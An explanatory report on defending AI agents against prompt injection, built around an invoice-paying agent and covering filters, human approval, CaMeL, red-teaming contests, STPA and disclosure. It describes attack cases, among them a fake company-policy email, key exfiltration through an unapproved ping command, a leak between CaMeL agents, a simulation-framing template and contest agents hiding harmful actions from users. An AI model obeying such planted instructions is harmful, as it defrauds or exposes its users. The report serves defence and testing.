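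Earlier tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead had a program propose a wording, try it, score the result and rewrite the most promising versions. Spotlighting, the kind of text marking that Microsoft uses, failed about 1% of the time against the fixed attacks and more than 95% of the time against the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the failure rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. One message that got past a filter claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. The message looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the policy is invented.

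These are worst-case figures. The attackers had a great deal of computing power and could see each filter's confidence scores. Someone emailing the furniture maker would learn much less from a failed attempt. But the results show that a low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is little evidence of how a filter will perform against a determined attacker.

Models have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, and none of the others resisted in more than ten. When weaker models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost every time. The attackers asked for harmless actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading, and a model might resist a request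 for a strange payment more often. The researchers, who work for Google DeepMind, had also switched off the defences outside the model. Still, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of the scenarios, and Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying only on the model's resistance.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A setup in which ordinary code checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, presumably because a program can easily search an answer for a secret it already has. A program can also easily look up an account number in a list of suppliers, but it can't determine whether an invoice is fraudulent.

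### A filter followed by a person

Many companies would start with an email filter and a clerk who reviews payments. Suppose the filter misses 5% of malicious emails and the clerk approves 90% of the bad payments that reach her. Both rates are invented, but the clerk's is close to that of Anthropic's testers, who approved a dangerous command about 86% of the time.

chance that one attempt succeeds = 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

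chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.045)^50 ≈ 0.90

The attacker can keep sending emails and needs only one to succeed, so a 4.5% risk is less tolerable than it sounds. The table shows how much a more careful clerk would help. The middle row uses the approval rate for the clearest version of the request in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| Bad requests the clerk approves | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 50 succeeds |
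|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 90% |
| 24% | 1.2% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22% |

Even with the most careful clerk, the attacker has a better than 20% chance of success. To cut that to about 5%, the company would also need a filter that misses only 1% of attacks.

### When the layers fail together

An email that fools the filter is probably more likely than others to fool the clerk, but multiplying the two rates assumes that it isn't. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was better at making its request look like a necessary part of the user's task. A request like that would probably seem reasonable to a person too.

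Suppose the filter stops 95 of 100 malicious emails, all of them crude, and lets through the other five, which look like ordinary business. In a test, the company shows the clerk all 100 resulting payment requests. She approves six of the crude ones and four of the disguised ones, so her measured approval rate is 10%. At work, she sees only the five disguised requests and approves four of them, or 80%.

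chance that one attempt succeeds = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

chance that at least one of 50 succeeds = 1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87

The company would have estimated 22% from separate tests of the filter and the clerk. It has to test the clerk on the attacks that get past the filter.

The filter and the clerk could also fail for the same reason if the agent writes the approval request, because an attacker who controls the agent then controls what the clerk reads. A safer approval screen takes the account number directly from the payment and the supplier's details from the company's records.

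The attempts may not be independent either. Fifty copies of the same email would probably all succeed or all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure may improve. The company can learn too. If it blocks the attacker for good after the careful clerk's first refusal, the outcome depends on whether she refuses the first bad request that reaches her.

chance that at least one of 50 emails reaches her = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

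chance that the attack succeeds = 0.92 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

This cuts the risk from 22% to 9%. With the clerk who approves 90% of bad requests, the risk falls only from 90% to 83%, because she rarely raises the alarm. These figures are again based on the assumption that the filter and the clerk fail independently.

### Taking away the power to pay new accounts

The company could instead remove the agent's ability to pay new accounts. The company's payment software would send money only to accounts on a list of verified suppliers, and the agent could not edit the list. As long as the software works and the list is correct, an email requesting payment to the attacker's account would fail even if it fooled the filter, the agent and the clerk.

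The agent could still overpay a real supplier, pay an invoice twice, or pay for goods that never arrived. A dishonest supplier, or someone who has taken over a supplier's bank account, could profit from any of these. If the agent can answer email, it could reveal prices to a competitor. It could also delay genuine payments by marking the invoices as disputed.

An attacker could also target whoever maintains the list, perhaps with a letter saying that a supplier has changed banks. This fraud predates AI agents, and the usual precaution is to phone the supplier on a number already on file. Someone who changes ten accounts a month has time to make those calls, unlike a clerk who has to approve a thousand payments. Under this measure, people make rarer and more important decisions, though no experiment described so far has tested people on requests this rare.

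### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

The list of accounts is an example of least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, generalises the idea. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an app. A separate piece of software, called a reference monitor, checks every action against a policy before it happens. The monitor must cover every way the agent can act, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor.

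A single gap is enough for an attacker. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it let "ping" run without approval. Ping checks whether another computer is reachable, and it looks up that computer's name first. Hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent read a password-like key and put it into the name, and the lookup would then send the key to the attacker's server.

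Companies often start from the permissions of the person the agent works for. Guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon Web Services recommends that an agent retrieve nothing its user couldn't open. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, quotes the guidance's principle that "The model is never the control". But Copilot already kept to its user's access rights when researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability, so the user's permissions are only an upper limit on what the agent should be able to access. A clerk may have access to payroll files, for example, but an agent that processes invoices doesn't need them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly states that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take.

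A sandbox confines the agent to certain files, programs and network connections. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a version built into the operating system. Task completion fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across four models, because the sandbox blocks the offending step and lets the agent try another way. But an operating system cannot distinguish a wrong payment from a right one if both use the same approved connection to the bank.

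People still have to decide what the agent may do and when to make an exception, and attackers can exploit those exceptions. Progent, a permission system for agents, lets a model propose changes to the rules during a task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when Progent's designers simulated a user who approves every change, the attack success rate still stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The designers ran that test themselves, but assuming a careless user is a sensible way to test how much a system depends on approval.

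### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to spot a dangerous combination of permissions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule resembles Willison's warning about combining private data, outside text and a way to send data out, but it also covers actions such as payments.

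The invoice agent has all three properties. The company could remove the first by letting the agent read mail only from verified suppliers, though an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. It could remove the second by having the agent copy details from invoices without seeing any company records, but then the agent couldn't compare them with the orders. Or it could remove the third by letting the agent only draft payments for the clerk to send.

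The last option satisfies the rule, but it is the arrangement that gave the attacker a 90% chance of success. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a request without checking it and says that the rule does not replace least privilege. The rule is good for identifying where a control is needed, but not for judging whether a person's approval is a strong enough control.

### Six designs for agents that read untrusted text

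In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that partly achieve this by restricting what the agent can do. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Design | How the invoice agent would work | What a person still decides |
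|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the clerk's request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the results | Which actions belong on the list, and anything not on it |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its steps before it opens any mail | Whether the amount and account are right |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns only a yes, a no or a number | Whether the invoice is genuine |
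| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads the mail and has no tools | Whether the details taken from the mail are right |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | What the program may do with details from the mail |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the clerk's request before the model writes its answer | Whether the payment is right, since this design guards against malicious text in the request |

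Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that collects the month's invoices for an accounts department. A model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent send other files. An attacker could do the same by submitting a fake invoice, which someone still has to catch.

They also recommend asking users to confirm sensitive actions, but only as an extra precaution, because even an attentive user could miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

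### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-model design with a program and tracks where every piece of information came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay this week's invoices from Alder Timber.

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program: find the invoices, extract the details, look up the orders, prepare the payments.
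2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs details from an email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return values such as an amount or an account number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policy, a set of rules in code, and allows or blocks the call.

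Suppose an email tells the agent to send the company's price list to a stranger. The email may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for sending the list. If the email gives a false account number, the program runs the same steps with the wrong number. Separating the two models wouldn't stop this attack, but the label can. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule forbidding any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data.

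That rule, applied literally, would block every payment in the example, because the amount always comes from the supplier's email. The furniture maker would need a more precise rule. The account must come from the verified list, and the agent may prepare the payment if the amount matches the purchase order. The clerk decides all other cases. If 950 of 1,000 invoices match, she has 50 decisions to make. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took 33 seconds over the clearest requests. At that rate, 50 decisions would take her about half an hour, and all 1,000 would take more than nine hours.

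CapLite, a related design for small models, has a simpler rule that allows a payment only if the user's own request states the recipient and the amount. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, report that no attack succeeded in 13,935 trials. But under this rule a clerk would have to type every amount, and so would gain little from having an agent.

CaMeL still lets an attacker choose between steps that are already in the program. For example, if the program says to pay at once when an invoice is marked urgent, an attacker can mark his invoice urgent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point this out and cite work showing that the interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted when it depends on untrusted data.

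A bigger problem arises when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the request as a trusted instruction and emailed the data to the outsider. The same could happen if the furniture maker's mail agent passed a written summary to a separate payment agent. The researchers fixed the problem by sending data and instructions through separate channels.

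### How much work does CaMeL prevent?

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, chat, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the data. Published accounts differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance in this test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks while keeping "comparable task performance". In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59.

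The rerun is poor evidence of CaMeL's best performance, because a competitor ran it with adapted code. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on tasks about industrial equipment. They first had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This loss is considerable, but it seems to shrink as models get better at planning.

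Most failures occurred because the agent's program lacked a step that the task turned out to need. For example, if an invoice refers to a second order that the clerk didn't mention, an ordinary agent would look it up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. A program can also continue with the wrong data. In some trials, one agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned those for nearby dates, and the next agent used them without detecting the mismatch.

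### What a mathematical proof covers

All these designs rely on some ordinary software, such as CaMeL's interpreter or the check on account numbers. Testing can show that this software works in the cases someone tried, while formal verification proves that it has a stated property in every case the proof covers.

This used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that AI suits the task because a small, reliable program checks every proof. A model's mistakes do no harm because the checker rejects any faulty proof and the model has to try again.

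Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), gives the example of a proof about a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including any an attacker might invent. No amount of testing could show this. The proof covers only memory errors in single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. It does not apply if a company runs the library with larger inputs or several threads.

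Suppose the furniture maker had a proof that its payment software never pays an account that is not on the list. No email, however cleverly worded, could make the software pay any other account. But this guarantee would hold only if the company runs the exact version that was proved, every payment goes through it, and the computer carries out the code correctly. The proof also wouldn't establish that the accounts on the list are legitimate, so it would still be valid if someone added a fraudster's account and the software paid it.

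Someone also has to write down what the software should do, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this among the burdens that remain once good tools exist. Sometimes nobody knows how to state the right property, which is why, according to the same article, the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified.

CaMeLoT extends the approach from the software to the agent's plan. Before the agent does anything, a program checks every path the plan could take against rules about order, such as never paying an invoice before matching it with its purchase order. If a path breaks a rule, the program sends that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan because it simplifies repeated steps, and a person still has to decide which rules matter.

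### Why companies do or don't use these designs

The largest obstacle is probably that defences limit what an agent can do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the 41 defences it reviewed could not handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Much office work involves such tasks. The furniture maker can accept a rigid agent because invoices follow a routine, but an assistant that answers varied email would lose much of its value if it were equally rigid.

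*WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that monitors a web agent and stops it when it detects a possible attack. The guard sometimes stopped harmless tasks, and asking the user once for verification restored some of the lost function. But an attacker can then try to get the user to approve a harmful request.

In tests for *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. The undefended agent took roughly 11 to 14 seconds per task, according to the paper's other figures, so CaMeL would take between two and twenty minutes. That delay is acceptable for a payment run that can be left overnight, but someone chatting with an assistant won't wait that long.

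In the *Landscape* survey, 33 of the 41 defences need extra computation, and estimates of how much vary with the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted two designs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The other, based on Fides, added 29.6 times, because it calls the planning model again at every step. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, but completed only 29% of its tasks under attack.

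Writing the policies takes people's time as well as computing power. *LivePI* (2026) reduced successful attacks on an agent to zero by adding seven rules, for example on access to cryptocurrency wallets. The paper calls the rules relatively simple, but the researchers who wrote them had also designed the attacks and knew which resources needed protecting. A company has to work this out for itself. At the furniture maker, the security staff may not know how part deliveries and credit notes work, and the accounts staff may not know how an attacker could exploit them. The rules also need updating whenever a supplier changes how it invoices. If the rules are too strict, the clerk gets more exceptions to approve and less time for each.

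## How can a deployed system be tested together with its users?

The furniture maker's defences consist of a model, a mail filter, a list of verified accounts, payment software and a clerk. The model's developer may publish a score for how well it resists prompt injection, but nobody publishes a score for this combination. Someone has to test the whole system, including the clerk, to find out how well it works.

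### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a way of scoring the results, that lets buyers compare models on equal terms. But companies give the same model different tools, data and settings, and their users differ too. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, point out that one model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records. Its benchmark score would be the same in both cases, although a failure with patient records would do far more harm.

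Kroll and colleagues explain this in terms of safety engineering. A benchmark score describes one component, while safety depends on how components, people and organisations interact. So an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. At the furniture maker, the agent may copy an account number correctly from an invoice, the screen may display it correctly, and the clerk may follow the procedure she was taught. If the invoice is forged and the procedure doesn't include phoning the supplier, the company still loses the money.

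### New attacks on an old benchmark

A score also depends on which attacks the testers try. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, showed this with an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests with AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out a task that the testers planted in the data.

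Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the benchmark's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and a buyer who saw only that figure would have thought the agent fairly secure. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked on the chat, banking and travel tasks, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

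CAISI then looked at five planted tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The average doesn't show how easy it was to get the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could then do further damage.

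When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks fail nearly every time. Testers therefore need to measure success over repeated attempts, because they can't reliably calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

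Prizes are one way to get many people to invent attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with support from the UK institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

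In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The test considers what the user sees, but it used an AI judge in place of the user, so it didn't measure whether a person would notice the attack.

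The requirement to hide the attack lowers the published success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For a company worried about stolen data, the 16% figure is more relevant.

Participants could also try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including these trial runs, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%. The table shows how much both studies' results depend on what the testers count.

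| Test | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, office tasks | Share of cases in which the agent carried out the planted task | 11% with the best old attack, 81% with the best new one |
| CAISI, five planted tasks | Average success rate | 57% with one attempt, 80% with 25 |
| Contest, by attempt | Successes divided by all attempts on a model | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
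| Contest, by scenario | Share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 100% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and others) |
| Contest, attacks re-run | Share of selected successful attacks, mostly from other models, that worked on this one | 2.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 53% (Qwen3 VL 235B) |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can keep trying.

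Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which is too strong. The test favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off their filters. But the rates average the attempts of beginners and experts, and successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, so participants had not run out of ideas. Some successes were partly luck, because many attacks failed when the researchers re-ran them on the same model.

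Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest and advised on its design. Participants saw the models only under made-up names, so they could not easily have favoured a particular developer.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions for finding new attacks on models that already resist known ones. In this competition, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so they would make a good starting set for testing a new system.

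Automated attackers can repeat this kind of test. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, and its attack program inserted text at points an outsider could reach. Real sessions make the test more realistic, but a model may behave oddly when it continues a session another model began. The attack program had also trained on Claude models, which makes comparisons between developers unreliable.

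### Who does the testing, and for whom?

The contest was a large red-teaming exercise, and critics argue that the results of such exercises depend heavily on who takes part. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The organisers differed on the purpose, the choice of testers and how much to publish. Testers with little time tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so the harder ones may have gone untested. In half of the cases, the organisers published no examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

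Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) add in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that red teamers' working conditions affect what they find. Employees may know a product well but be unable to raise a concern publicly. They may also overlook harms that people like them rarely suffer. The work can be distressing, since testers may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, and their essay draws mainly on what happened to social media moderators, because few researchers have studied red teamers directly.

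Both papers mostly cover offensive or discriminatory output, but the contest suggests that the choice of testers matters just as much in security. One participant created a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. Slight variations of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the organisers might not have learned of the weakness.

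Microsoft's red team defends red teaming but doesn't claim that it can make a system secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from a possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Two of the team's operations found problems that a benchmark of the model would have missed. In one, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In the other, an outdated video component gave the team a way to reach internal resources.

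Bullwinkel and colleagues consider people essential for choosing which risks to test and for judging answers in specialised fields. Their testers also play ordinary users who cause a failure by accident, but a security expert in that role may behave quite differently from a real user, such as a tired clerk. The paper presents five case studies but doesn't report how many weaknesses the team found or how many Microsoft fixed. It provides good evidence that red teaming finds serious flaws, but it can't show how many the team missed.

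*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the narrower criticism that most current efforts concentrate on technical flaws in models and ignore decades of experience in cybersecurity. This is a reason to widen red teaming rather than abandon it. Feffer and colleagues offer questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These cover the testers' expertise and incentives, whether their resources match a real attacker's, and who has to fix what they find.

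### Matching the test to the attacker

Gekker and colleagues want specifications that tailor each test to a particular kind of attacker, from persistent criminals to the best-equipped foreign governments. A specification would set the testers' expertise, time, budget and initial access, and state which tactics they may use, such as malware, deceiving staff or entering the building. Without such detail, a company can give its testers too little time, forbid the most promising attacks, and still announce that it passed.

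The proposal also includes deadlines for fixing the weaknesses a test finds, such as two weeks for urgent ones and four weeks for high-priority ones, and a new test to check the repairs. Some exercises would take place without the security team's knowledge, to see whether it detects the intrusion.

Irregular would profit from demand for such tests, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A more serious problem is that, by Gekker and colleagues' own account, no commercial service can fully imitate a top foreign intelligence agency, so even a detailed specification could give false confidence. It could also be so demanding that companies refuse to adopt it.

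The idea is easier to apply to ordinary criminals. For the furniture maker, a specification might describe a fraudster who knows the names of two suppliers and can send 50 emails and phone the clerk posing as one of the suppliers. A benchmark of the model would leave out the phone call, which may be what persuades the clerk.

### Tracing one wrong approval

Red teamers look for ways to break a system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, instead gives analysts an orderly way to work out how a system, including the people in it, could fail. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on something and receives feedback about it. The controller may be a person, a program or an organisation, and it may act on a wrong picture of the situation.

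Suppose the furniture maker's clerk has to decide on any payment to an account that isn't on the verified list. Following the four steps that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe, an analyst could proceed like this:

1. Name the loss and the hazard. The loss is money paid to a fraudster. The hazard is a payment to an account that nobody has confirmed with the supplier.
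2. Draw the control loop. The clerk controls the payment software by approving or refusing, and gets her feedback from the approval screen. Her manager controls her work through procedures and deadlines.
3. Describe an unsafe action. The clerk approves a payment to a new account when the number came from an email and nobody has phoned the supplier.
4. Work out why she might do this, and what would prevent it.

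The last step might produce the following table, with a test for each explanation.

| Why the clerk might approve | Possible change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen does not show where the account number came from | Show the source and the date of the last phone check | Compare the old and new screens |
| She thinks the software has already checked the account | Mark unchecked accounts clearly | Ask clerks what they think the software checks |
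| The agent writes that the supplier has confirmed the change | Take this information only from company records | Plant an instruction that makes the agent write it |
| She phones the number on the forged invoice | Display the number already on file | Send a simulated invoice with a false phone number |
| She has 40 payments left and an hour to finish them | Let her postpone doubtful payments | Repeat the test at the end of the month |

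Each of these explanations is possible even with a careful clerk, and only the third involves an attack on the model. Other unsafe actions can occur in the same loop. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of actions that are missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, too long or too short. The clerk might refuse a payment after the bank has sent it, or stop checking halfway through a batch.

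In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an agent that manages a calendar. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the reason to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, but one could try to cause the same leak. Doshi and colleagues turned the requirement to leave out private details into a rule that software can enforce: an email must not contain data that is private from its recipient.

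A program checked a simplified model of the agent by exploring every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The model treats confirmation by the user as a safeguard, so the guarantee depends on the user paying attention whenever the agent asks to send something private.

STPA takes a lot of work. Rismani and colleagues applied it to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators. For the insulin system alone, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. The researchers report that the method revealed hazards that build up from several problems and helped connect each harm with someone who could prevent it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates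 that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can help draft these lists, but people still have to decide which entries are realistic.

These studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but neither Doshi and colleagues nor Rismani and colleagues tested whether it prevents more incidents than a cheaper review would. Their examples are mostly about accidents, so an analyst who wants to cover attacks also has to consider that someone may deliberately create the conditions for an unsafe action.

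### Testing people at work

STPA shows how the clerk might make mistakes but not how often she makes them. The experiments on supervising agents described earlier used recruited participants, and in some experiments a third or more of the requests were harmful. A field experiment would measure employees during their normal work, with attacks as rare as the test allows. The hospital phishing study, with its random assignment and control group, is a good precedent.

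A large company could randomly assign half its payment teams to a new approval screen and leave the others with the old one. It would mix simulated fraudulent invoices with the real ones, and the payment software would block payment of any simulated invoice that a clerk approved. Assigning whole teams would reduce the chance that clerks with different screens warn each other.

Rare attacks make such an experiment slow. Suppose clerks refuse 20% of fraudulent payments with the old screen, and the company wants to detect an improvement to 30%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real improvement), the number of simulated attacks is:

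attacks per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

If one request in 1,000 is a simulated attack, the two groups together have to process 580,000 requests. A hundred clerks who each handle 50 a day would need 116 working days. They would need longer in practice, because repeated attacks on one clerk or team reveal less than attacks on unconnected people. More frequent attacks would shorten the experiment but could make the clerks more alert than usual.

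The furniture maker's only clerk would see about a dozen simulated attacks a year, too few to compare two screens. The supplier of the payment software could instead run the experiment across many customers and use the result to improve the screen for all of them.

The experiment depends on some deception, since a clerk who knows which invoice is false cannot be tested on it. The company can announce in advance that it will simulate attacks, explain each one afterwards, and keep individual results out of performance reviews. If clerks expect punishment, they may hide their mistakes, so the company would find out about real attacks later. It should also get suppliers' consent before using their names. Before every test, it should check that no money can leave, because the hacking exercises that reached real companies show that assumptions about the test environment can be wrong.

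### What a full test should report

There is no settled way to score a whole system. In the agenda for their April 2026 meeting, the National Academies still listed how to assess and benchmark AI security as a question for discussion. But the tests above suggest which quantities a buyer needs. Suppose a software supplier sends 50 simulated fraudulent invoices to each of 20 customers and also observes 20,000 ordinary invoices. It might report these invented results:

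| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt against the agent | The agent prepared 120 of 1,000 fraudulent payments (12%) |
| Success per attempt against the whole system | Clerks approved 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Success per target | At least one payment got through at 9 of 20 companies (45%) |
| Harm after success | Half the payments were under €3,000; the largest was €90,000 |
| Detection time | Staff reported 30 of the 60 within two days; 12 were still unreported after 30 days |
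| Lost function | The system delayed 400 of 20,000 ordinary invoices (2%), by one day on average |

The difference between 12% and 6% shows how much the clerks contributed. The successes were concentrated in nine companies, so the supplier should find out what the other eleven did differently. Perhaps their clerks had more time, or always phoned the supplier.

An average detection time would mislead, because it would have to leave out the 12 payments that nobody reported. Those could be the most expensive, since a bank is more likely to recover money after two days than after a month. The report should also include lost function, because a system that refused every invoice would have a perfect security score.

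The test report should also state what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, which defences were on, and whether the staff expected an attack. It should list each kind of harmful action separately, as CAISI did.

The results apply only to the system that the supplier tested. A new model may behave differently, and a new screen or a smaller team may change how carefully people check. For such changes, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes requiring the system to detect when a model's abilities or freedom to act exceed what its safeguards can handle, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For the furniture maker, that could mean going back to sending every payment to the clerk until someone has tested the new version.

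## How do reports of flaws and incidents reach those who can act?

A test of the furniture maker's system may show that a certain wording makes the AI model ignore its instructions. The furniture maker cannot repair the model, so it has to tell its software supplier, who has to convince the model's developer. Other companies that use the model also need a warning. Ordinary software has had a procedure for such reports and warnings for decades, but it works poorly for AI models.

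### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor follows the instructions, confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. An authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, gives the flaw a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name.
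4. The vendor prepares a fix. The finder keeps quiet in the meantime, typically for a few months, under what is called an embargo.
5. The vendor and the finder publish the details, and customers install the fix.

EchoLeak followed this path, except that customers had nothing to install.

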